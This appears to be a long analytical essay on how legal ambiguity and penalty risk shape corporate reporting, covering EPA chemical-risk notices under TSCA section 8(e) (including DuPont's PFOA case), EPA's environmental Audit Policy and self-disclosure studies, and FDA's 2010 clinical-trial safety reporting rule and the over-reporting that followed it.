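Some companies sent findings to EPA without filing them as mandatory reports. EPA accepts voluntary notices marked "For Your Information", which are meant for people with useful information about a chemical but no duty to report it. The chemical industry had sent more than 800 by June 1991. Some contained findings that the sender was obliged to report, and EPA issued notices of non-compliance to companies that had filed such findings on time but labelled them voluntary.

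A company that is unsure of its duty can see this as a sensible hedge. EPA gets the data, and the company avoids giving plaintiffs a quotable statement that its product may pose a substantial risk. But EPA processes mandatory notices first, so the label can delay the warning. The audit programme let companies settle these cases for $5,000 a study by listing what they had already sent.

Companies have almost stopped filing voluntary notices as a hedge. Between 2022 and 2024, EPA received an average of five voluntary notices a year and 552 formal ones. EPA's insistence on the correct label may partly explain the decline, although the totals do not show how many of the earlier voluntary notices were hedges.

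### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that persists in the body and the environment, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 2004 EPA alleged that the company had known since 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and that it had also withheld evidence that the chemical had reached drinking water near the plant. DuPont denied breaking the law. In December 2005 it agreed to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million, more than ten times the maximum penalty for a company under the audit programme.

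DuPont's duty to report was ambiguous in some respects. The blood result showed exposure rather than illness. Under EPA's 1991 guide, new evidence of significant exposure could be reportable if the company already knew or suspected that the chemical caused serious harm. The duty to report the blood result therefore depended on what DuPont believed about PFOA's toxicity, which outsiders could not easily check. EPA's guidance on widespread contamination, which was relevant to the water, was suspended for twelve of the years in question.

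Doubt alone does not explain such a long silence very well, because companies could resolve it at little cost. A company could ask EPA, or in 1991 it could register for the audit and hand over a human study it was unsure about, paying $15,000 at most. Neither option protected it against lawsuits by workers or neighbours. If a company expected such lawsuits, clearer guidance would have removed an excuse for silence, but the risk of being sued would have remained its main reason to stay silent.

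EPA guidance now covers blood tests directly. The agency's question-and-answer page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, says that a company should report new blood or urine data on a chemical known to have serious toxic effects if the data show a level of exposure that EPA did not know about. A company could still dispute whether the effects were "known".

### Where the guidance is clearer, and where 3M says it is not

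EPA has come closest to a bright-line rule for chemicals that kill test animals quickly. Toxicologists measure this toxicity by the dose that kills half the animals. The 1991 guide set numerical thresholds for that dose, and EPA has since changed them.

| Dose by mouth that kills half the animals | 1991 guide | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 mg/kg | Report | Report |
| 5 to 50 mg/kg | Report if people are, or could reasonably be, exposed | Report |
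| 50 to 500 mg/kg | Consider exposure and other factors | Consider exposure |
| Above 500 mg/kg | Consider exposure and other factors | Not reportable |

In 1991 a company had to use some judgment about whether to report any lethal dose above 5 mg/kg. Now it has to do so only for doses between 50 and 500 mg/kg. A company that finds a lethal dose of 40 mg/kg for a laboratory chemical must therefore report a result that it typically would not have reported in 1991. If it finds a lethal dose of 600 mg/kg, it no longer has to consider reporting it, unless the animals showed other serious effects.

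EPA says that these thresholds are not binding and that it will take its guidance into account in enforcement, but this does not guarantee that a company that follows the guidance will avoid penalties. The thresholds reduce ambiguity about what to report, but some ambiguity about liability remains.

3M, a manufacturer that files under section 8(e), told EPA in its comments on the paperwork review that many parts of the guidance are "ambiguous and engender confusion". EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal* contains the complaint and the agency's reply. 3M said that the guidance is scattered across official notices, a guide and lists of questions, and that EPA has withdrawn, reinstated and changed parts of it over the years. It singled out contamination that is not an emergency, writing that "reasonable minds can differ" on the points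 companies must judge: whether the contamination is widespread and previously unsuspected, how hazardous the substance is and how many people it might reach.

It also pointed out that much of the guidance dates from 1991 and assumes animal testing. Companies increasingly use non-animal methods, and the thresholds give no guidance on how to interpret the results. This shift in testing has made the duty less clear again, even though its wording hasn't changed.

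EPA agreed that the guidance needs updating and said it would publish a consolidated draft for comment in 2026, covering contamination thresholds and the newer test methods. 3M had also asked for regulations, but EPA declined to adopt any for now. The updated guidance will help companies predict what EPA wants, but they still won't have a binding rule to rely on.

### Penalties or guidance?

By mid-December 2025, EPA had received 25,222 initial notices, including those from the audit programme. The serial numbers in the 1991 guide indicate how quickly the early ones arrived.

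| Period | Initial notices | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 1977 to June 1979 | 291 | About 116 |
| 1983 and 1984 | 74 | 37 |
| 1987 and 1988 | 130 | 65 |
| January 1989 to June 1991 | About 470 | About 190 |
| 2022 to 2024 | About 1,660 | 552 |

The number of notices fell by about two-thirds between the late 1970s and 1983–84. The policy statement stayed the same over that period, so the clarity of the guidance cannot explain the drop. Part of the early total was probably a backlog, because EPA had set a deadline in 1978 for reporting older findings.

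Reporting roughly tripled between 1987–88 and 1989–91. The capped penalties cannot explain that rise either, because the audit did not begin until July 1991. EPA had adopted a tougher penalty policy in May 1987 and was bringing cases, nearly all over late reports of animal studies. In July 1989 it published detailed answers about which toxicity findings to report. Companies therefore had clearer instructions and more reason to fear penalties at about the same time, and the totals cannot show which mattered more.

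The cap on penalties is the best explanation for why companies submitted so many old studies at once in 1991 and 1992. The guide helped them recognise which studies they should have reported, but without the cap they would have owed very large penalties for them. The cap made reporting affordable, and the threat to pursue companies outside the programme made it risky not to report. The cap cannot explain the 552 notices a year that companies file now, three decades after the programme ended. Better guidance, continuing fear of penalties and changes in the amount of testing could all have contributed to those.

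A later case at Hewlett-Packard, the computer company, also suggests that guidance alone was not enough. EPA charged the company with several TSCA violations in 1998, and Hewlett-Packard then agreed to audit its other facilities, with its total liability for the audit capped at $600,000. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* records that Hewlett-Packard submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which could have become a million-dollar case without the cap. The 1991 guide had been available for years, but the company submitted these reports after it had agreed to the audit and knew its maximum liability.

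EPA estimates that a notice takes about 50 hours to prepare and costs roughly $5,100, so even a modest chance of a $1 million penalty should persuade a company to file. The cost of paperwork is therefore unlikely to explain the low number of notices in the 1980s. Companies must have thought that the duty did not apply, that EPA would not catch them, or that reporting would hurt them more in other ways.

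Many companies also had nothing to report because they had not tested their products. A 1984 National Research Council study, cited by GAO, found no information on health effects for almost 80% of the chemicals it sampled. Toxicity tests still produce most section 8(e) notices, and nearly all of these come from large and medium-sized companies, which can better afford the tests. In recent years, about 35 companies have filed all of each year's notices, an average of 16 each.

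## Companies that report their own environmental violations

In the 1990s the brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that beer spilled during production was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines based on that disclosure. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how such cases led to calls to protect companies that investigate themselves. By August 2001, 26 states had passed laws that kept audit documents out of court (a privilege), spared companies penalties for violations they reported themselves (an immunity), or did both.

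EPA opposed these state laws, arguing that they hid evidence of wrongdoing. In December 1995 it issued its own alternative, usually called the Audit Policy, and revised it in 2000. Unlike the 1991 chemical audit programme, the Audit Policy covers every environmental law that EPA administers and has no closing date.

### What EPA offers and what it asks for

EPA's civil penalties have two parts. One recovers the money a company saved by breaking the law, such as the cost of a filter it did not buy. The other, the "gravity-based" part, is the punishment. Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company that meets nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. If it meets all of them except the first, it pays 25% of that penalty. In both cases EPA will generally not recommend criminal prosecution of the company, though it may still recommend prosecuting individuals. EPA can always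 recover the savings, but may waive this part of the penalty if the savings are insignificant.

| Condition | What a company may be unsure of |
|---|---|
| It found the violation through an audit or a compliance system | Whether its system shows enough "due diligence" |
| Legally required monitoring did not reveal the violation | Little |
| It tells EPA in writing within 21 days | When the 21 days began |
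| It acts before the government or a third party finds the violation | Whether discovery was already "imminent" |
| It corrects the violation, normally within 60 days, and repairs any harm | What repairs EPA will want |
| It takes steps to prevent a recurrence | Little |
| It has no recent record of the same or a "closely related" violation | What counts as closely related |
| The violation caused no "serious actual harm" or imminent danger, and broke no existing order | How much harm is serious |
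| It cooperates with EPA | How much information EPA will request |

The 21 days begin when any employee or agent has an "objectively reasonable basis" for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. If a technician noticed the warning signs of a leak a month before a manager heard of it, the deadline may already have passed. EPA advises companies in doubt to disclose and let the authorities decide whether there was a violation, which encourages companies to over-report as a precaution.

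It is less clear whether serious violations will qualify for relief. By 2000 EPA had never refused relief on the ground that a violation caused serious harm or imminent danger. That record may have reassured some companies, but it would look the same if companies with serious violations never applied.

The policy is also only guidance, so EPA may depart from it in a particular case or change it without public notice. Some companies asked for a binding regulation, but EPA declined, partly because a policy is easier to amend.

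### What companies said about certainty

EPA's *Audit User's Survey Results Part I* (1998) and its later parts record the answers of 50 organisations that had used the agency's audit policy. Forty-four said they would use it again. Twenty-four said they would have disclosed without it, five said they would not have, and many of the others did not know.

One undecided company said it had failed to file a report, but that the lapse posed no threat to the environment. Inspectors had never audited the plant for such lapses, so the company had a good chance of escaping notice. It wanted to correct the error, but said reporting might have been too expensive without "the certainty of fine reduction".

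Several respondents complained about the policy's wording. One asked EPA to "take the ambiguity out of the language", and another wanted the policy to be "predictable". The most specific complaints were about the reporting deadline, which was then ten days. Some respondents counted it from when a technical employee had reason to suspect a violation, others from when a senior manager did or when a lawyer had confirmed it. One pointed out that EPA's explanatory notes allowed late reports in complex cases but the policy's text did not, so a company that read only the text might wrongly conclude that it was too late and not report the violation.

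Another respondent was already the target of an enforcement initiative when it disclosed further problems, which EPA would probably not have found. EPA told it that the policy did not apply. The company concluded that anyone under investigation should not self-report.

These answers are good evidence that the conditions confused companies, but poor evidence of how many disclosures the confusion prevented. The questionnaire went only to companies that had disclosed something, so the survey left out any company that read the conditions and decided to say nothing.

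### Mostly missing paperwork

EPA regularly cited the number of disclosures as a sign of success. Pfaff and colleagues examined what companies were disclosing by coding EPA's files on self-disclosed cases from 1994 to 1999 and comparing them with the cases EPA had brought through ordinary enforcement, in its administrative courts and in federal court.

| | Self-disclosed | Found by ordinary enforcement |
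|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| All others, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation | $5,674 (before any reduction) | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in federal court |

More than half of the self-disclosed violations came under one section of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires companies to tell local authorities about hazardous substances on their sites. Discharging pollutants into water without permission made up about 11% of administrative cases but only 0.03% of self-disclosures.

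Counting by violation made the EPA's self-reporting programme look more widely used than it was. In March 1998 an EPA newsletter described 600 violations that companies had disclosed. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 of them, because it had not told state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

A missing form isn't always trivial, since firefighters may need to know what is in a burning building. Pfaff and colleagues therefore used fines as a rough measure of severity across different kinds of violation. Self-disclosed violations had lower average fines, both overall and under most individual laws. For EPCRA violations, the average fine was $6,825 for those that were self-disclosed and $13,847 for those in administrative cases.

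### Three explanations for the missing serious cases

Pfaff and colleagues show that the way EPA calculates relief favours paperwork violations, however clear its conditions are. A company that discloses still owes whatever it saved by breaking the law. If it stays silent, it risks the whole penalty, but only if EPA finds out. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when

*gravity-based share of the penalty > 1 − chance that EPA finds the violation*

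GTE had saved only $52,264 by not sending its notices, while the gravity-based part of its penalty was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. For such a company, disclosure pays if the chance of discovery is more than about 2%. If a factory had instead saved $500,000 by not repairing its pollution controls and faced a total penalty of $1 million, disclosure would cost it $500,000, so it should come forward only if it thinks EPA is more likely than not to catch it. The size of the penalty doesn't affect this comparison. The vagueness of the policy doesn't affect it either, because the calculation assumes that the company is certain to receive its relief.

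EPA's eligibility rules also exclude some serious violations. Factories that discharge waste into rivers often have to sample it by law, and violations found in required sampling do not qualify. Pfaff and colleagues doubt that mandatory monitoring explains the whole pattern, because companies did disclose a few emissions violations and EPA's inspectors found many that monitoring had not prevented. But the exclusion makes self-reported violations less comparable to those found through ordinary enforcement than they appear.

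A third possibility is that minor violations are more common. Suppose companies commit 9,000 paperwork violations and 1,000 pollution violations, and disclose a tenth of each. Paperwork violations will then make up 90% of self-disclosures, even though companies disclosed both kinds at the same rate. If inspectors concentrate on pollution and find 450 pollution violations and 90 paperwork violations, paperwork will make up 17% of their cases. These numbers are invented, but the resulting percentages are close to the real ones.

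Nobody knows the true mix of violations, so the data cannot rule this out. The lower fines within each law cannot rule it out either, because inspectors may pursue the worst violations of every kind. The percentages therefore show that EPA learned about very few serious violations from companies' own reports, but they do not prove that companies hide serious violations more often than minor ones.

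Pfaff and colleagues also raise the possibility that some companies report trivial violations as a "red herring" to keep inspectors away from worse ones. Later studies found that disclosure brings fewer inspections. *Should You Turn Yourself In* (Stafford 2007) found this at hazardous-waste facilities, where those with poor records benefited most. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2007) found the same under the Clean Air Act, except that facilities with clean records benefited most. A company with something to hide could exploit either pattern. However, a later version of the second paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Distraction is therefore unlikely to be the usual motive, though the improvement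 is an average, and some companies could still have disclosed for that reason.

### Whether inspections prompt disclosure

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006) compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations under EPA's Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that EPA had caught breaking the law in the same period. The companies that disclosed had faced more inspections in the previous two years, an average of 0.89 per facility against 0.37. But they were also much larger, and once Stretesky allowed for size, type of violation and other differences, neither inspections nor enforcement actions had a statistically significant effect on whether a company disclosed.

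The type of violation mattered far more. Stretesky, in *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, reports that 58% of the companies that disclosed violations had violated EPCRA, compared with 8% of those that EPA caught. With the other differences held constant, the odds that a company had disclosed a violation rather than been caught were almost 14 times as high if the violation came under EPCRA. Stretesky suggests that companies see little risk in admitting a reporting lapse, whereas the penalty for an emissions violation may be more uncertain. That would mean ambiguity about liability discourages disclosure, but Stretesky did not measure how uncertain companies were.

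In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been inspected or faced an enforcement action, or if EPA had singled out their industry for attention.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the comparison groups. Short and Toffel asked what makes a facility more likely to disclose. Stretesky asked what distinguishes companies that disclosed from companies that EPA caught, and inspections contribute to both outcomes. Suppose that among 1,000 rarely inspected companies, 10 disclose a violation and EPA catches another 10. Among 1,000 frequently inspected companies, 20 disclose and EPA catches another 20. Short and Toffel's approach would show that inspections doubled the number of disclosures. Stretesky's approach would show no effect, because half of the known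 violators disclosed at each level of inspection.

This cannot be the whole explanation. In a 2005 study limited to the Clean Air Act, Stretesky and Gabriel also compared companies that disclosed violations with companies that regulators had caught. According to Toffel and Short, Stretesky and Gabriel found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. Inspections may matter more for air pollution, which EPA actively looks for, than for the EPCRA paperwork violations that dominated the larger study. Stafford also found that hazardous-waste facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors visited them often. On balance, the evidence suggests that companies disclose more when they expect EPA to catch them.

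The evidence on legal protection is also mixed. Short and Toffel found more disclosure among facilities that had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, reported that state privilege and immunity laws had no effect on self-auditing or disclosure. Stoner and Miller both worked for EPA, which opposed those laws, but the survey they used was conducted by the National Conference of State Legislatures.

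### Leniency without vagueness

These studies show how companies respond to inspections, immunity and reduced penalties. None of them compared a vague version of the Audit Policy with a clear one, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of ambiguity.

*An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) isolates the effect of leniency in a laboratory experiment. Volunteers ran imaginary firms that earned more if they accepted a higher risk of an accident. They knew the chance of an audit and, in six of the seven versions, could report an accident for a fixed penalty. Many did so when that penalty was lower than what they could expect to pay by staying silent, but larger discounts for reporting also led them to take less care. When volunteers had to pay to find out whether an accident had happened, the experimenters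 could get many disclosures only by accepting more accidents. The volunteers knew every rule and price in advance, so their behavior was not a response to ambiguity.

EPA came closer to testing the effect of certainty in December 2015, when it introduced an online portal called eDisclosure. Kirkland, in *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*, explains that if a company certifies that an EPCRA violation meets all nine conditions, the portal automatically confirms that there will be no civil penalty, provided the disclosure is accurate and complete. For all other disclosures, the company receives only an acknowledgement, and EPA decides whether it qualifies for relief only if the agency later considers enforcement. The portal therefore gives companies certainty mainly about the violations they were already most willing to disclose.

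If uncertainty had held back many EPCRA disclosures, their number should have jumped. EPA, Japan's environment ministry and Kirkland have published cumulative totals that allow a rough check.

| Period | Organisations disclosing per year | Facilities covered per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to September 1999 | About 180 | About 730 |
| October 1999 to 2006 | About 480 | About 1,230 |
| 2006 to about 2021 | About 410 | About 1,160 |

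Disclosure grew after the 2000 revision, which more than doubled the time allowed for disclosure and clarified how the policy applied to companies with several sites. But disclosure had already risen every year before that, so the revision may not have caused the growth. There is no sign of a jump after 2015. Companies made a little over 2,000 disclosures through the portal in roughly its first five years, or about 400 a year. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) reports that the agency received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners in fiscal 2025, covering 957 facilities.

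The mix of violations that companies report has changed more than the number. EPCRA accounted for 72% of the violations in Pfaff and colleagues' data and about 55% in Kirkland's breakdown, while the Clean Air Act's share rose from 0.15% to 17%. EPCRA's share fell even though automatic relief for EPCRA violations should have raised it. The shift may mean that companies now admit to more pollution, but a Clean Air Act violation can also be a late report or a missing record, and the breakdown does not separate these from pollution.

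EPA was poorly placed to find out whether companies were disclosing their most serious violations. In 2022 its Inspector General reported that the agency had no national guidance on screening the non-automatic disclosures for criminal conduct or imminent hazards, and that most regional offices did so inconsistently or not at all. By then more than 10,000 organisations had disclosed violations, about fifteen times the 670 that EPA had cited in 2000 as evidence of widespread use. That total can rise for decades even if companies disclose almost nothing about their most serious violations.

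## Drug companies that send too many safety reports

Companies told EPA little about their most serious violations, but companies testing new drugs send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thousands of urgent safety reports that contain almost no useful information. FDA rewrote its reporting rule in 2010 to reduce the number of reports, but over the next four years its cancer-drug office received slightly more per drug programme than before.

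### Three tests for an urgent report

Before a company tests an unapproved drug on people in the United States, it normally files an investigational new drug application, or IND. Doctors called investigators then run the trial at hospitals and clinics. They tell the company about serious medical problems their patients have, whether or not they think the drug caused them, and the company decides which to report urgently.

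The federal rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, requires an event to pass three tests. It must be serious, which covers death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity, a birth defect and comparable emergencies. It must be unexpected, which means the investigator brochure, the company's guide to the drug for trial doctors, does not list it at that severity or level of detail. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. There must also be a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event, which the rule defines as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship".

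Once the company decides that an event qualifies, it has 15 days to tell FDA and every investigator it supplies with the drug. If the event was fatal or life-threatening, the company must tell FDA within seven days of first hearing about it.

A company can apply the first two tests largely by checking a list, but the third needs judgment. Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer, said it causes people "the most angst", according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017).

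### Why one heart attack proves so little

*New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (Sherman and Woodcock, 2011) gives the example of a heart attack in a trial of elderly patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients take the drug, 1,000 take a placebo, and 2% of people their age have a heart attack each year. If the drug is harmless, about 20 patients in each group will have one within a year. If it raises the risk by a quarter, about 25 patients taking it will have one, and the drug will have caused five of these. Those five may look just like the other 20, so even when the drug is dangerous, there is only a one-in-five chance that it caused any particular heart attack.

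Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, is different because it is rare and drugs are a well-known cause. If an illness strikes one untreated person in a million each year, a case would occur by chance in a trial with 1,000 patients about once in a thousand years. A single case is therefore informative, and the company should report it.

For common events such as heart attacks, the rule requires the company to compare the groups and report if the events are more frequent among patients taking the drug. Suppose it finds 30 heart attacks on the drug and 20 on the placebo. A harmless drug would have a result at least that bad about one time in ten. The rule sets no numerical threshold for when such a difference is "evidence to suggest" that the drug caused it. The comparison also requires someone to find out which patients received the drug, and this can bias the trial if the people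 running it learn who they are.

### A higher threshold for reporting

FDA had once asked companies to report much more readily. *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* (2016) traces this to 1993, when investigators stopped a trial of a hepatitis B drug after a patient's liver suddenly failed. Five patients eventually died. The paper describes how an FDA task force then looked for ways to make companies suspect the drug even when its effects resembled a patient's disease.

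In 1997 FDA advised companies to report serious, unexpected events when a causal relationship "cannot be ruled out". Nobody can rule out that a drug contributed to a heart attack, so a company following this advice would have reported the heart attack. In 2003 FDA proposed writing the phrase into its definition, but the proposal was unpopular, and in 2010 the agency chose "evidence to suggest" instead.

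| Event, if serious and unexpected | "Cannot be ruled out" (1997 advice) | "Evidence to suggest" (2010 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| One heart attack in an elderly patient | Report | Do not report |
| One case of Stevens–Johnson syndrome | Report | Report |
| 30 heart attacks on the drug, 20 on placebo | Report each one | Company must judge the imbalance |

The 2010 rule also made the company responsible for judging whether the drug caused a patient's problem, because an investigator sees only a few patients while the company has data from every trial of the drug. Under the rule, companies were not supposed to send urgent reports, except in unusual cases, of the outcomes a trial was designed to measure, such as deaths in a heart drug trial.

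The FDA expected about 90% fewer reports, according to the *Summary of the Multi-Stakeholder Meeting held July 21-22, 2015* (2015) from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership of regulators, companies, researchers and patient groups.

### What FDA found when it read the reports

FDA staff checked whether the rule had worked. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agency's Office of Hematology and Oncology Products received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014. The number that companies sent per IND each year rose slightly after FDA published the rule. The staff also audited 160 randomly selected reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative.

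Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, adds that 54% of the reports described an event that the company already listed as a known risk. Only 38 of the 160 reports passed all three tests. Of those, 16 described events that FDA would anticipate in such patients even without the drug, like the heart attack in the elderly trial, leaving 22. Chuk also said that in half of the cases the company included no judgment about causation.

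With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could plausibly lie between about 9% and 20%. FDA's own staff counted the reports that met the agency's criteria, which may differ from the number that changed someone's mind about a drug. The audit also had no comparison sample from before 2010, so it cannot show whether the reports had become better or worse. Larger or more complicated trials could have pushed up the number of reports per IND. But if companies had generally cut their reports by 90%, these totals would have shown it.

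### The cost to investigators and ethics boards

A company sends each report to every investigator using the drug, so a report that takes the company little effort can create a lot of work for investigators. If 100 investigators' offices each spend 15 minutes on a report, they spend 25 hours in total. WCG, which sells software for distributing these reports, says its products have delivered more than 200 million safety alerts.

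In late 2014, CTTI surveyed 201 investigators and other staff at cancer-trial sites. CTTI (2015) found that 81% received more than 20 safety reports a month. In the final results, 39% estimated that the reports took more than 20 hours of staff time a month (CTTI, 2016). Most respondents had noticed no change in the number or quality of reports over the previous year.

Investigators at one practice, Tennessee Oncology, reviewed more than 40,000 reports in 2014. Each investigator reviewed over 4,000, or about 16 every working day. Jeffrey Infante, who directed drug development there, told the CTTI meeting that in ten years no such report had changed how he treated a patient, apart from changes to the trial plan and letters to doctors about important new risks.

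Many investigators coped by signing reports without reading them. CTTI interviewed 13 investigators and site staff, and all but one said this was typical. In the larger survey, 68% of investigators said the lead investigator reviewed every report, but only 49% of other staff agreed. Some respondents used the reports, most often to start a conversation with patients about new safety information. The interviewees preferred the separate alert emails that companies send when a serious finding will change the trial.

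The reports also reach institutional review boards, the ethics committees that protect trial patients. About a fifth of survey respondents said their site had refused to process some reports, mostly because the reports did not meet the board's requirements. Yet FDA expects investigators to forward these reports. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting*, Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, an FDA official, said the agency assumes a company has already analysed an event before reporting it, so the ethics board needs to see it. When companies skip that analysis, the boards have to sort through the unanalysed reports.

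The worst result of over-reporting is a missed warning. If a board receives 50 reports in a month and only seven are informative, it has to find those seven among the rest. FDA staff also have to read all the reports. Robert Temple, then a senior FDA drug official, warned in the same discussion that a company that reports everything might itself "miss something important".

### Was the 2010 rule clear?

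The rule was clear about most of the reports the auditors rejected. Under the rule, a company must report an event as a suspected reaction "only if" there is evidence that the drug caused it, and must pool common events instead of reporting them one at a time. More than half of the audited reports concerned events the company had already listed as known risks. Deciding whether an event matches the list can take some judgment, for example about severity, but much less than deciding what caused it. Ambiguity about causation therefore cannot explain most of the uninformative reports.

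The rule was much less clear about pooled data. BIO, a biotechnology trade group, complained that FDA's draft guidance did not specify how often companies should compare the groups or what should prompt them to do so. It also worried that companies would have to reveal mid-trial which patients were taking the drug. Years later, Temple acknowledged that people could debate how large a difference should trigger a report: "Do you need nominal significance or is a good strong mean enough?"

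This uncertainty may have led companies to send some of the individual reports. A company that does not know whether 30 heart attacks against 20 is enough to report may send all the individual cases to be safe. It could then say it had concealed nothing, although it would have left the analysis to FDA. That could explain reports like the 16 that described anticipated events, but it explains the larger number about known risks less convincingly.

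More than three years after the rule took effect, 46% of the investigators in CTTI's survey and 37% of other site staff were unaware of it. Investigators do not decide what goes to FDA, but they often blame the drug for events it probably did not cause. Byatt, Mileham and colleagues say in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution* that these errors add to the uninformative reports. Companies told CTTI they were reluctant to overrule a doctor who had seen the patient.

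### Fear of the inspector

CTTI also surveyed 28 drug-company respondents and interviewed seven drug-safety leaders at five large companies. The interviewees said companies report too much because they fear the consequences of misjudging whether a drug caused an event. They worried that an FDA inspector might disagree with a decision not to report and cite the company for "hiding" events. They asked FDA to explain what would happen if they made a mistake, which is a question about liability rather than scope.

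Suppose a report costs a company $500 and an inspector's finding would cost it $500,000 in extra work and delay. The company therefore reports any event with more than a 0.1% chance of a finding. If clearer wording cuts an event's chance from 2% to 0.2%, the company will still report it, because 0.2% is above that threshold. These figures are invented, but they show how a rule can become much clearer without changing what companies do.

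Lawsuits add to the pressure on drug companies to report, because not reporting often seems the greater legal risk. Drug companies told CTTI that they feared how a court would view a company that had reported only a few of the many events investigators had linked to its drug. The FDA rule also makes reporting less legally risky, because it lets a company deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused harm. Chemical companies, by contrast, worried that reporting a danger would give plaintiffs evidence against them.

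FDA has done less to penalize over-reporting. Some companies told CTTI that they wanted to avoid a citation for sending too many reports, so there was some risk. But when someone in the WCG discussion asked whether companies that ignored FDA's advice would face consequences, Temple talked about collecting better data and perhaps writing more guidance, and did not threaten penalties. Banks face the same imbalance in Takáts's "crying wolf" model.

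The evidence that companies over-report out of fear comes mainly from their own accounts. Respondents volunteered, CTTI does not know how many people could have answered, and companies look better saying they were cautious than admitting they did not do the analysis. Robert Goodwin of Pfizer, who presented the company findings, described an attitude of "if there is any question, just report", and said that laziness might also play a part in some cases.

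### Foreign rules, habit and the cost of analysis

A company running a trial in several countries has to apply different tests to the same event, so it could have to report the event in Britain but not in the United States. BIO pointed out that Britain's drug regulator told companies to use the more cautious judgment when they and the investigator disagreed about causation. The regulator also told them to treat an event as related to the drug if there was too little information to judge. Under FDA's rule, the company makes the judgment itself and should not report an event without evidence that the drug caused it.

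Companies can send different reports to different countries. Merck reports an event abroad if either the investigator or the company suspects that the drug caused it, but reports it to FDA only if the company does. Foreign rules therefore do not force companies to over-report in the United States, although they make it easier and cheaper to send every country the same reports. They also poorly explain the reports about known risks, because the disagreement BIO described is about causation.

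Habit probably matters as well. Once a drug is on sale, companies must report serious, unexpected events to FDA without first judging whether the drug caused them. Goodwin said that companies seemed to blur these rules with the ones for trials. A safety department that handles both kinds of report can easily apply the broader practice to trials, especially if its staff learned the job when FDA still wanted a report whenever a company could not rule out the drug as the cause.

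Analysing pooled data also takes people and money. Temple thought companies over-report mainly because the work is "not so simple to do", particularly for a small company with no safety experts. An early tally of CTTI's survey supports him. Of 14 large companies, 12 said they had reduced their reports since the rule, and seven of those put the reduction at 50% or more. None of the five small companies had seen any reduction.

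Five companies are too few to say much about small firms. The large companies' answers are also hard to reconcile with FDA's totals, which did not fall. The survey covered all kinds of drugs, while FDA counted only reports to its cancer office. Companies that had made progress may also have been more willing to respond.

### Two companies that cut their reports

Merck cut the number of safety reports it sent to FDA and US investigators by more than 90% within six weeks of changing its procedures. It hired more doctors to review cases and trained them to require evidence before blaming the drug. They classified cases with too little information as unrelated to the drug. Merck also stopped sending follow-up reports that contained nothing doctors could use.

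Eli Lilly cut its safety reports by 50% to 80%. Before a trial, its staff list the serious events they expect among the patients even without the drug. If one of these later looks too common, the company refers it to a small committee of doctors, a safety scientist and a statistician who do not work on the trial. Unlike the trial team, the committee can see who received the drug. Between March 2011 and April 2015, Lilly carried out 45 of these pooled assessments on 15 drugs, and 24 of them found a suspected reaction.

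Both companies worked under the same rule as everyone else, so its wording did not prevent a large reduction. But they needed specialist staff, support from senior managers and confidence that FDA would accept their decisions. CTTI's meeting summary notes that companies found it easier to change after FDA had commented on their plans. FDA's comments reduced their uncertainty about liability, even though the rule stayed the same.

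Merck and Lilly reported their own results, and a lower count does not prove that a company sent the right reports. Some people at the meeting similarly called FDA's 90% target at best a stand-in for the real aim of protecting patients. Lilly's figures are more persuasive than a count alone because they show that the company found possible reactions through pooled analysis while sending fewer individual reports.

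### The guidance of December 2025

FDA took 15 years to finish its guidance on pooled data. It issued general guidance on the rule in 2012, a draft on pooled analysis in 2015 and a combined draft in 2021. In December 2025 it published the final version, *Sponsor Responsibilities*, with a companion document for investigators, and withdrew the 2012 guidance.

The final version of the guidance addresses some of the industry's complaints. According to the notice from FDA (2025), it changes the recommended methods so that companies less often need to reveal who received the drug, and adds advice for small programmes and rare diseases. These changes should make pooled analysis easier for companies that lack the resources of Merck or Lilly. But the guidance does not bind FDA or anyone else, and the rule still sets no numerical threshold for when an imbalance must be reported.

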